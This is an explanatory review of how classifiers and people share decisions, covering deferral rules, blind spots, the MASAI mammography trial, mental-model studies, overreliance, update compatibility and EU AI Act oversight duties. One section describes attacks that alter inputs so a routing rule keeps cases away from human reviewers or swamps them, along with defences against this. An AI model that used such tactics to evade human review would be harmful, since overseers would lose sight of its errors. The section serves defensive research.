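The workers were right only about 70% of the time, so the system combines their replies with its own estimate. Suppose it has four possible labels for a word and gives "location" a probability of 0.5. If a worker replies "location", the probability rises to 0.875, and if a second worker agrees, it rises to 0.98. Asking a third time would probably cost more than it was worth.

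Werling and colleagues tested the system on finding names in sentences and on recognising four celebrities, using replies they had collected in advance. The F1 score for names reflects both missed names and false alarms, and 100 is perfect.

| Method | Questions per word | F1 score, names | Questions per photograph | Accuracy, faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 1.0 | 80.2 | 1.0 | 93.6% |
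| Majority of five workers | 5.0 | 87.3 | 5.0 | 99.8% |
| Classifier alone, learning from true labels | none | 60.9 | none | 79.9% |
| Asking until a fixed threshold | 0.61 | 88.3 | 2.66 | 93.5% |
| On-the-job learning | 0.45 | 88.8 | 2.37 | 99.2% |

On names, the system outperformed five workers using less than a tenth as many questions, though the simple threshold did nearly as well as the system. The reduction in questions was much smaller on faces.

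However, the system asks questions only where it is uncertain, so confident errors such as the white dogs never reach a worker.

### Why routing by confidence misses blind spots

All of these rules need the real probability that the classifier is right, but the owner often uses its confidence instead. If the classifier gives white dogs a confidence of 0.97 but gets 40% of them wrong, the rule with a threshold of 0.96 never sends one to a person.

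In an invented example, a classifier makes 500 errors on 10,000 cases, and 120 of these errors are in a slice of 300 cases on which it is highly confident. People are 90% accurate and can review 500 cases. If the owner sends them the 500 cases on which the classifier is least confident, all of which lie outside the slice, they review 150 of its errors. If the owner instead sends them the whole slice and the 200 least confident cases, which contain 80 errors, they review 200 errors.

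| Cases reviewed | Classifier's remaining errors | People's errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| 500 least confident | 350 | 50 | 400 |
| Slice and 200 least confident | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Slice and 200 least confident, if people are 60% accurate on the slice | 300 | 140 | 440 |

Reviewing the slice prevents 50 more errors with the same amount of work. But if people are only 60% accurate on the slice, they make 120 errors in its 300 cases, exactly as many as the classifier, and the owner would have done better to have them review other low-confidence cases. The two plans prevent the same number of errors when people are about 73% accurate on the slice. The owner should therefore test people on perhaps 50 cases from the slice before changing the routing, using true labels from a more reliable source, such as a biopsy.

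Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest something close to the second plan, "silencing the model" when a new input falls into a group where their search has found confident errors. The owner runs the search once and can use the result on every later batch until the classifier or the data change. Retraining that lowers the classifier's confidence on that group can have a similar effect.

Silencing the classifier on a slice also creates work, because people must decide the cases it would have got right, which in the example is 180 of the 300. The system also has to recognise the slice in new inputs. That is easy if the description is "light fur" and the system can measure colour. It is harder for "pneumothorax without a drain", because the system must detect drains and nobody knows in advance which patients have a pneumothorax. The owner would have to send a person every X-ray without a drain that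 the classifier calls healthy, which could be most of the X-rays.

### Deferral in medical screening

CoDoC, which Dvijotham and colleagues at Google presented in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, is an early example of learned deferral on clinical data. It decides whether to accept a diagnostic classifier's result or rely on the usual clinical process. It learns this from past cases, using only the classifier's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis for each. On data from British breast screening, it produced 25% fewer false alarms than two readers with arbitration, missed no more cancers and reduced clinicians' work by 66%. On tuberculosis, it reduced false alarms by 5 to 15% for three of the five classifiers tested.

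CoDoC can learn that clinicians do better than the classifier in some score ranges, even ones where the classifier appears confident. But it doesn't take the images as input, so it can't distinguish cases in a blind spot from ordinary cases with the same score. The results also come from records of past cases, so the routing didn't affect anyone's care.

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested routing in actual care. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with Transpara, a commercial system. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores from 1 to 9, and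 two read those with a score of 10, about 7% of the total. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas, and radiologists were told to look at these marks only after their own reading.

The system decided only whether a second person would look at a woman's case. One person always did, and could still find a cancer that the system had given a low score.

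The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and either before the next one or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The interval cancer counts below come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), and the rest from Hernström and colleagues.

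| | With Transpara | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, which ecancer presents as a reduction, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial showed that the new method was not more than 20% worse, as it was designed to do, but it didn't show that the method prevents interval cancers.

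Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of cancers found at screening, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. However, screening with Transpara found 76 more cancers while interval cancers fell by only 11, so most of the extra cancers probably wouldn't have been diagnosed within two years without it. Some would have turned up later, when they might have been harder to treat, and some might never have caused harm. Later screening rounds should help to distinguish the two groups.

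MASAI is good evidence that a hybrid system can save people's time without missing more cancers. It doesn't isolate the effect of the routing, though, because radiologists also saw Transpara's scores and marks. A trial that used Transpara only to choose the number of readers might have had a different result.

### Which cancers does the classifier miss?

MASAI compares two ways of screening, so it doesn't directly show what Transpara missed. Invasive lobular cancer, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, may be a blind spot. The Transpara group had more cancers of most types, but only 31 invasive lobular cancers, compared with 40 in the other group. With numbers this small, chance could easily explain the difference. Hernström and colleagues mention a Spanish study with a similar pattern and a retrospective study that found no tendency for lobular cancers to get low scores.

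Evidence from other systems also counts against the idea that classifiers tend to miss invasive lobular cancers, so the case for it is weak. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* covers 309 women whose second cancer, in the other breast, was found on a mammogram by a classifier, by radiologists or by both. Eight of the 66 cancers that only the classifier found were invasive lobular, compared with one of the 38 that only radiologists found.

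The same study contains a better candidate. The share of cancers missed depended on the woman's earlier surgery (the percentages follow from the study's counts):

| Earlier surgery | Cancers | Missed by the classifier | Missed by radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the breast removed | 161 | 16% | 17% |
| Whole breast removed | 148 | 8% | 26% |

Sending women who had partial removal to radiologists instead of the classifier would gain nothing, because radiologists missed just as many of these cancers. An owner who looked only at the classifier's errors would send them anyway, because it missed twice as large a share after partial removal. Having both read every mammogram would have caught all 309 cancers. This is partly because the table leaves out any cancer they both missed, but it does show that their errors were different enough for each to help the other.

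The Radiological Society of North America's *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?* reports on a Korean study of 1,097 invasive cancers. The software missed 14% of them, more often when the tumour was small, the breast tissue was dense or the cancer lay outside the usual areas. Radiologists judged 62% of the missed cancers, or about 9% of all the cancers, visible enough to act on. Radiologists had also missed about a third of the cancers that the software missed. ecancer's *AI effective at detecting advanced breast cancer but misses some cases* gives miss rates of 17.2% for luminal cancers, 14.5% for triple-negative and 9% for HER2-positive. None of these is far above the 14% average, so routing cases by cancer type would achieve little. Doctors also learn the type from a biopsy, long after the routing decision.

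The reason to keep one human reader for every mammogram is that the classifier sometimes gives a low score to a cancer that a person would catch. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* found that only 1.8% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening were among the 70% of Norwegian examinations with the lowest scores. But in a smaller and older test, seven cancers were among the half of examinations with the lowest scores, and *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence* reports that radiologists considered six of them clearly visible. *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* describes 24 more recent cases with scores from 1 to 7, of which reviewers judged only five visible.

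Deferring to a radiologist can't help if the radiologist can't see the cancer either. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reviewed 46 interval cancers, 19 of which had received low scores. Radiologists who looked again, knowing there was a cancer, still saw no sign of it in 12 of the 19.

The owner also has to repeat these checks when the software changes. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that version 1.7 gave the top score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers, and version 2.1 to 93.5%. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45%. The update therefore mostly improved the scores of cancers that radiologists were already finding.

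### Unequal benefits

A system that hands its least confident cases to a person may help some groups much more than others. Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied classifiers that decline to answer when their confidence is low. On five image and text datasets, declining more often raised average accuracy but could also widen the gaps between groups. In some groups, accuracy even fell on the cases the classifier still answered.

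This can happen when a classifier is less confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Suppose it gets 40 of 100 white dogs right, because the nose narrowly outweighs the fur colour, and its 20 least confident answers are all correct. If it declines to give those 20 answers, its accuracy on the remaining white dogs falls from 40% to 20 out of 80, or 25%.

Passing the 20 cases to a person doesn't solve the problem. A person who is 90% accurate gets two of them wrong, which raises the number of errors on white dogs from 60 to 62, while the reviews improve the results for other animals.

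One reply is that the underlying problem is the classifier's unequal accuracy across groups, which declining to answer only magnifies. When Jones and colleagues trained classifiers to have similar accuracy on every group, declining more often improved accuracy for all of them. Another remedy is to hand over cases by slice. Sending all 100 white dogs to the same person would cut the errors from 60 to 10. Both remedies require the owner to know which groups to check.

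The MASAI trial allows such a check for breast density, which makes cancers harder to see. For women with extremely dense breasts, Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that sensitivity was 71.1% with Transpara and 60% without it. This gain is larger than the gain for all women, so the hybrid system seems to have narrowed the gap in sensitivity between these women and women overall. The trial didn't record race or ethnicity, so nobody can make the same comparison for racial or ethnic groups.

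### Attacks on the routing

Deferral gives attackers another target, because an altered input can change who decides a case as well as what the classifier answers. An attacker might keep a case away from a person who would recognise it, or send people so many routine cases that they have no time for the important ones. The routing rule can be vulnerable to these attacks even if the classifier's answers are hard to manipulate.

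In *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025), Montreuil and colleagues applied adversarial training to the routing itself, for systems that add a routing rule to an existing classifier. A follow-up extended the method to systems that train the classifier and the routing rule together. They report that routing became more stable under attack, with little loss on ordinary inputs. Their mathematical guarantees describe what the training objective leads to under ideal conditions, and don't ensure that a particular altered input will reach the right person. Like other adversarial training, the method is also weaker against kinds of change that it wasn't trained on.

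A simpler precaution is to send a small random share of all cases to a person, whatever the routing rule recommends. An attacker can't affect that selection by altering an input. If 1% of cases get a random check, a person should see about ten of every 1,000 altered inputs an attacker sends. Most would still get through, but the owner would have a good chance of noticing the attack, and the checks would occasionally reveal a blind spot that no attacker had found.

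## Do people decide better when they know where the classifier fails?

Under a deferral rule, the system chooses whether the classifier or a person decides each case. In many workplaces, a person instead sees the classifier's answer to every case and makes the final decision. For example, a doctor might see a prediction that a patient will soon return to hospital and decide whether to offer extra support.

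Whether the doctor believes the prediction depends on their mental model, which here means their belief about when the classifier errs. A doctor with a poor mental model will accept some wrong predictions and override some right ones.

### Learning the pattern by trial and error

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how people form mental models. They used a game in which online workers check objects on an assembly line for defects. A simulated classifier called Marvin labels each object, and the worker either accepts the label or presses a "compute" button. Pressing the button always gives the right label but earns the worker nothing, which represents the time a doctor would have to spend on a case after ignoring the classifier. Accepting a right label earns 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one costs 16 cents.

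The researchers set the true labels at random, so workers couldn't learn to spot defects themselves. They could only learn which objects Marvin got wrong, using visible features such as shape, colour and size. If p is the chance that a label is right, accepting it pays when:

p × 4 > (1 − p) × 16

This means p has to be above 0.8. Suppose Marvin labels 80 of 100 objects correctly. If the 20 errors are all on the 20 red squares, a worker who notices this can accept the other 80 labels and earn $3.20. If every label has the same 20% chance of being wrong, accepting everything earns 80 × 4 − 20 × 16 = 0 cents, and no other strategy does better on average.

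A blind spot that people can describe is therefore easier to work around than the same number of scattered errors. But people also have to be able to see the feature that defines it. If Marvin failed on objects with certain contents and the worker saw only the outside, the errors would look scattered.

Bansal and colleagues hired 25 workers for each version of the game. Workers did better when Marvin failed on one kind of object, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. They did worse when the objects had more visible features, which gave the workers more possible patterns to consider.

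Workers also found it harder to learn where Marvin failed when its errors were less consistent. In the simplest version, Marvin was wrong about every object of one kind and right about everything else. When it was wrong about only 85% or 70% of that kind, learning was harder, but workers still improved over time. When it was wrong about 85% of that kind and 15% of everything else, only about half of the workers chose the better action, and this improved little over time. Workers also had less to gain from learning in this version, because accepting Marvin's label for an object of any other kind earned an average of 1 cent instead of 4.

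One worker's record shows how slowly a mental model can develop. Marvin failed on small circles. The worker first learned to reject its labels for small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and took about 45 rounds to work out that colour was irrelevant. The worker learned each lesson by making a mistake, which is a bad way to learn about a medical classifier.

The game probably makes learning look easier than it is. Workers found out immediately whether each decision was right, whereas a doctor may wait weeks or never find out. To remove spam, Bansal and colleagues also left out the lowest-scoring quarter of workers, some of whom may have tried and failed to find the pattern.

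People who understand a failure can sometimes avoid it. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a combat game in which researchers had made the AI fail in specific situations. In one version, the AI stopped attacking when an enemy was in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood this could use their own units to draw enemies out of that quadrant. Similarly, someone who knows that a classifier fails on grainy photographs can retake the picture in better light.

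### Telling people about the failures

A developer who has found a blind spot can tell users about it. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested this with 225 online workers on three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images, and identifying birds. For each task, some people worked alone, some saw a simulated classifier's answers, and some saw those answers with warnings about the classifier's weak spots.

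Each person judged 30 items. The classifier got 19 of the 20 ordinary items right, but only two of five in one weak group and one of five in another. For the ten items in the weak groups, people in the third condition saw a message such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

The effect depended on whether people knew what to do with the warning. The classifier often confused two kinds of woodpecker that people could tell apart on their own. People who saw only its answers did worse on these birds than people without it, but people who also saw the warnings did not. Across the whole bird task, people with the classifier and the warnings did better than either people or the classifier alone.

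The warnings about reviews gave people less information to decide with. Someone who learns that the classifier is usually wrong about reviews with more than three exclamation marks still may not feel able to judge such a review. But there are only two possible answers, so reversing the classifier's answer would have been right four times in five. A participant who did this in both weak groups would have got 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 of the 30 reviews right. Accepting every answer would have given 22, and the average participant got fewer than 22 right in every condition. The warnings made no significant difference to accuracy on the weak groups.

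For satellite images, overall accuracy was about the same in all three conditions, probably because people were already about 90% accurate without help.

On the review and bird tasks, people who had both the classifier and the warnings were significantly more accurate than people who worked alone, but not significantly more accurate than people who had the classifier without warnings. Because the second comparison is the one that tests the warnings, the study's overall results support them less than they first appear to. However, with only about 23 people per group after exclusions, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

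Such warnings would also be harder to give in a real system, which has to recognise that a new input belongs to the weak group. The alternative is to teach people to recognise the pattern themselves. Mozannar and colleagues tried this in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), using questions about Wikipedia passages and a simulated AI system that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. Fifty people worked through nine teaching examples and wrote down a lesson from each. They then either answered each of 15 test questions themselves or handed it to the system without seeing its answer.

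The 50 taught participants scored an average of 58.2 out of 100 on a measure of word overlap with the right answer. Another 50 people, who had no teaching but could see the system's answers, averaged 57.6. Only 25 of the taught participants drew the right lessons, such as that the system was good at questions about musicians. Those 25 averaged 62.8, while the other 25 averaged 53.5. Part of this difference may arise because careful readers are likely to do better at both the lessons and the questions.

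Even people who had learned the right lessons often didn't apply them. They scored 53 on the questions they handed over to the system. Choosing those questions at random would have given an average score of about 47, since the system got seven of every 15 test questions right, and choosing perfectly would have given a score close to 100.

In their next attempt, *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), Mozannar, Lee and colleagues generated the lessons automatically. They recorded how people decided with and without the AI system to find out when people already relied on it. An algorithm then looked for groups of similar inputs on which relying on the AI more, or less, would reduce errors. A language model described each group, and the algorithm improved the description by looking for inputs that fitted it but lay outside the group, or that were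 in the group but didn't fit it. Participants learned the resulting rules in a training session called onboarding.

In one task, participants spotted traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads, with 50 people in each experimental group. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5. Some participants also saw a recommendation on each item to use or ignore the system's answer.

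| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI system alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People with the system | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with the system, after onboarding | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with the system and recommendations | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with the system, onboarding and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

On traffic lights, onboarding raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, and people decided faster. The improvement in accuracy was barely significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.042). No other change from "people with the system" was significant on either task. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that onboarding didn't help with the exam questions because GPT-3.5 was so much better than the participants, and because its explanations often indicated uncertainty.

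They also ran the traffic-light training with groups found by Domino, the slice discovery method. Domino looks for the system's errors, whereas the new algorithm looks for cases where people rely on the system too much or too little. Accuracy after training with Domino's groups was 80.4%, which was not significantly better than with no training. The 2.2-point gap between the two kinds of training could also be chance. Still, the new algorithm's aim makes sense, because there is little point in teaching people about a failure they already notice.

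Matching a new case to a description can be difficult even when the description is right. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) reports that teaching people about a language model's failures improved their predictions of its errors on ten subjects and made them worse on four. On those four, people seem to have applied the descriptions to questions that didn't clearly fit them. The paper proposes testing whether people can predict errors, not only whether their final decisions improve. This would help to separate two problems in the earlier trials, since people may not recognise a weak spot, or may recognise it and still not know the answer.

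### Following a wrong answer

Overreliance means accepting an answer that one should have rejected. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) measures one form of it as the share of tasks on which the person was right at first, the AI system was wrong, and the final decision was wrong. This measure leaves out cases where the person had no view of their own or would have been wrong anyway.

A classifier's blind spots, where it is confident but often wrong, can lead people to rely on it too much. If a classifier labels white dogs with a confidence of 0.97 but gets 40% of them wrong, a person who accepts every answer above 0.95 will make 40 errors on 100 white dogs, even if they would make only two alone. Accepting such answers may work well for other animals, so the person has good reason to keep doing it.

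*Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025) gives an example of how misleading evidence affects people. Testers looked for defects in video games with help from a model that described each scene and judged whether it contained a defect. When the description was wrong, testers with the model were right 35.2% of the time, compared with 41.5% for testers working alone. When the description was right but the judgement was wrong, testers with the model were right 51.7% of the time, compared with 37.0% for those working alone.

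People could therefore reject a bad conclusion if the accompanying information was sound. Misleading information was more harmful, although testers who also had detailed background knowledge reached 44.5% when the descriptions were wrong. A high confidence score on a wrong answer is also misleading, and it gives people nothing to check against the picture.

Plausible errors also seem to do more damage than obvious ones. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people reporting illegal online content had to identify the legal provision it broke, with help from a language model. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy, and near misses lowered it more than out-of-scope answers did. Evaluative AI, a format that presents evidence for and against possible answers, reduced the damage from wrong advice. But people took longer with it, and when the advice was right, they were less accurate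 (82.0%) than with conventional explanations (86.7%).

Explaining an answer may only make people more confident in it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people made a decision alone, then saw the AI system's prediction, and then an explanation. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 but didn't improve their accuracy, which was 48.8% at the end. People who were more confident beforehand were less likely to switch to a conflicting recommendation, with each extra point of confidence lowering the odds by about 42%. This helps when their confidence is justified, but it also makes them harder to correct when they are wrong.

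People may also prefer output that helps them less. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a study of 210 people who could accept or question an AI partner's output in a placement task. People made some of their best decisions when the output was hedged, but they rated the exchange as less smooth. They rated generic output as smoothest and accepted almost all of it. A company that chooses a format by user satisfaction could therefore pick the one people check least. Hedging also requires the system to detect its own uncertainty, which a classifier doesn't do in a blind spot.

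### Combinations that do worse than one partner alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of more than 100 experiments to compare people using AI with the better of the two working alone. On average, people using AI did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). They did better than people alone, but that is a lower standard when the AI alone does better than people alone.

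People and the system together tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate, and worse than the system alone when the system was more accurate. For example, suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time and a person 80%. If the person overrides one answer in five, without any sense of which ones are wrong, the combined accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 80% = 88%. Accuracy can drop this way because the person's answers are less likely to be right than the ones they replace. The person can improve on the classifier only by overriding mostly where it fails, which requires a good mental model of the classifier.

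Results also depended on the type of task. The losses were in tasks where people chose between options, as they do when they use a classifier. Results were significantly better in tasks where people created something, such as text. The bird and traffic-light trials were exceptions among the decision tasks, because people who knew about the classifier's failures did better than either people or the classifier alone. In both trials, people working alone did about as well as the classifier, or better, on the cases that mattered, which fits the general pattern.

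Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. The studies were almost entirely different from those in the earlier analysis. People working with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52) worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most experiments did not test the AI system alone. The analysis excludes simple classifiers, so it shows that the problem has persisted with newer systems but does not improve the estimate for classifiers.

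The newer analysis found better results when people and AI divided the work, for instance by handling different parts of a task. This gives some support to deferral, although deferral divides cases rather than parts of a task. Crowdworkers also benefited less from AI than other participants did. The trials by Bansal, Cabrera and Mozannar all used crowdworkers, so professionals might learn more from the same warnings. However, these findings compare different experiments, and other differences between the experiments could explain them.

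AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers for the 2026 analysis. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check rather than a formal test of reliability. The agreement with the 2024 results makes a large error in the main finding less likely.

### When a repair disrupts the team

Changing a classifier can make people's knowledge of where it fails out of date. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who has learned to trust a hospital's classifier on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate instead of 95% but makes errors on elderly patients.

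Suppose there are 1,000 patients, 200 of them elderly, and all 50 of the old classifier's errors are on younger patients. The doctor accepts its answers for the elderly and correctly decides the other cases herself, so she makes no errors. The new classifier makes only 20 errors, but all are on elderly patients, so she accepts all 20 unless someone tells her where the new one fails.

Bansal and colleagues measure the risk with a compatibility score:

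compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

In this example, the old version got 950 cases right, and the new one gets 930 of those right, so the score is 930 / 950 = 0.98. A score of 1 means no new errors. An update that scores 0.98 can still do harm, because every new error lowers the score equally, whichever patient it affects. If the 20 new errors were on younger patients instead, the score would be the same, but the doctor would catch them all. Bansal and colleagues therefore also define a stricter, local compatibility, which allows no new errors on cases where a particular user trusts the classifier. A developer can check this only by finding out what users believe about the classifier.

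The researchers tested the effect of updates in the assembly-line game by raising Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85% after 75 of the 150 rounds. In the compatible version, Marvin went from failing on, say, all blue squares to failing only on small blue squares, and workers' scores improved. In the incompatible version, the update introduced errors on objects that Marvin had got right before. Workers then earned less than they would have with no update, because they had to learn the new pattern of errors.

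The payoffs partly explain the result. A worker who made every choice correctly would earn 75 × 0.80 × 4 cents = $2.40 in the second half without an update, and 75 × 0.85 × 4 cents = $2.55 with one. The update is therefore worth at most 15 cents, while accepting one wrong label costs 16 cents. Where errors carry a small penalty or an update improves accuracy much more, an incompatible update could still be worthwhile.

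Ordinary retraining often produces incompatible updates. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers for three tasks, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The table shows the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Task and type of classifier | AUC, old | AUC, new | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
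| Reoffending, neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Credit risk, logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Credit risk, neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Death in hospital, logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Death in hospital, neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

The AUC rose every time, yet the new versions got wrong between 24% and 60% of the cases that the old versions had got right. These percentages may be unusually high, because the increase from 200 examples to 5,000 is larger than most real updates. AUC also measures only how well a classifier ranks cases, so it can rise even if the classifier gets fewer answers right at a particular cut-off.

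To make updates more compatible, Bansal and colleagues add a penalty for new errors during training:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × (ordinary loss if the old version was right, otherwise 0)

With λ at 2, an example that the old version got right counts three times as much as one it got wrong. Raising λ at first made updates more compatible with little loss of performance, but high compatibility could reduce performance a lot. The researchers also tried training the new version to imitate the old one's scores, but this teaches it the old mistakes too. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to each user, which improved the trade-off on average but helped some users far more than others.

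When a developer repairs a blind spot, the penalty protects slices that the classifier already handles well, which also guards against the Whac-A-Mole problem. It doesn't help users who keep overriding the classifier on the repaired slice because nobody has told them about the repair. Cabrera and colleagues suggest issuing new descriptions with each update, which could help with both problems if users can apply them.

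### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act turns some of these concerns into legal duties for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or override its output. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, including measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. Neither article sets a minimum accuracy or specifies how well overseers must be able to predict errors. The Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The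 duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.
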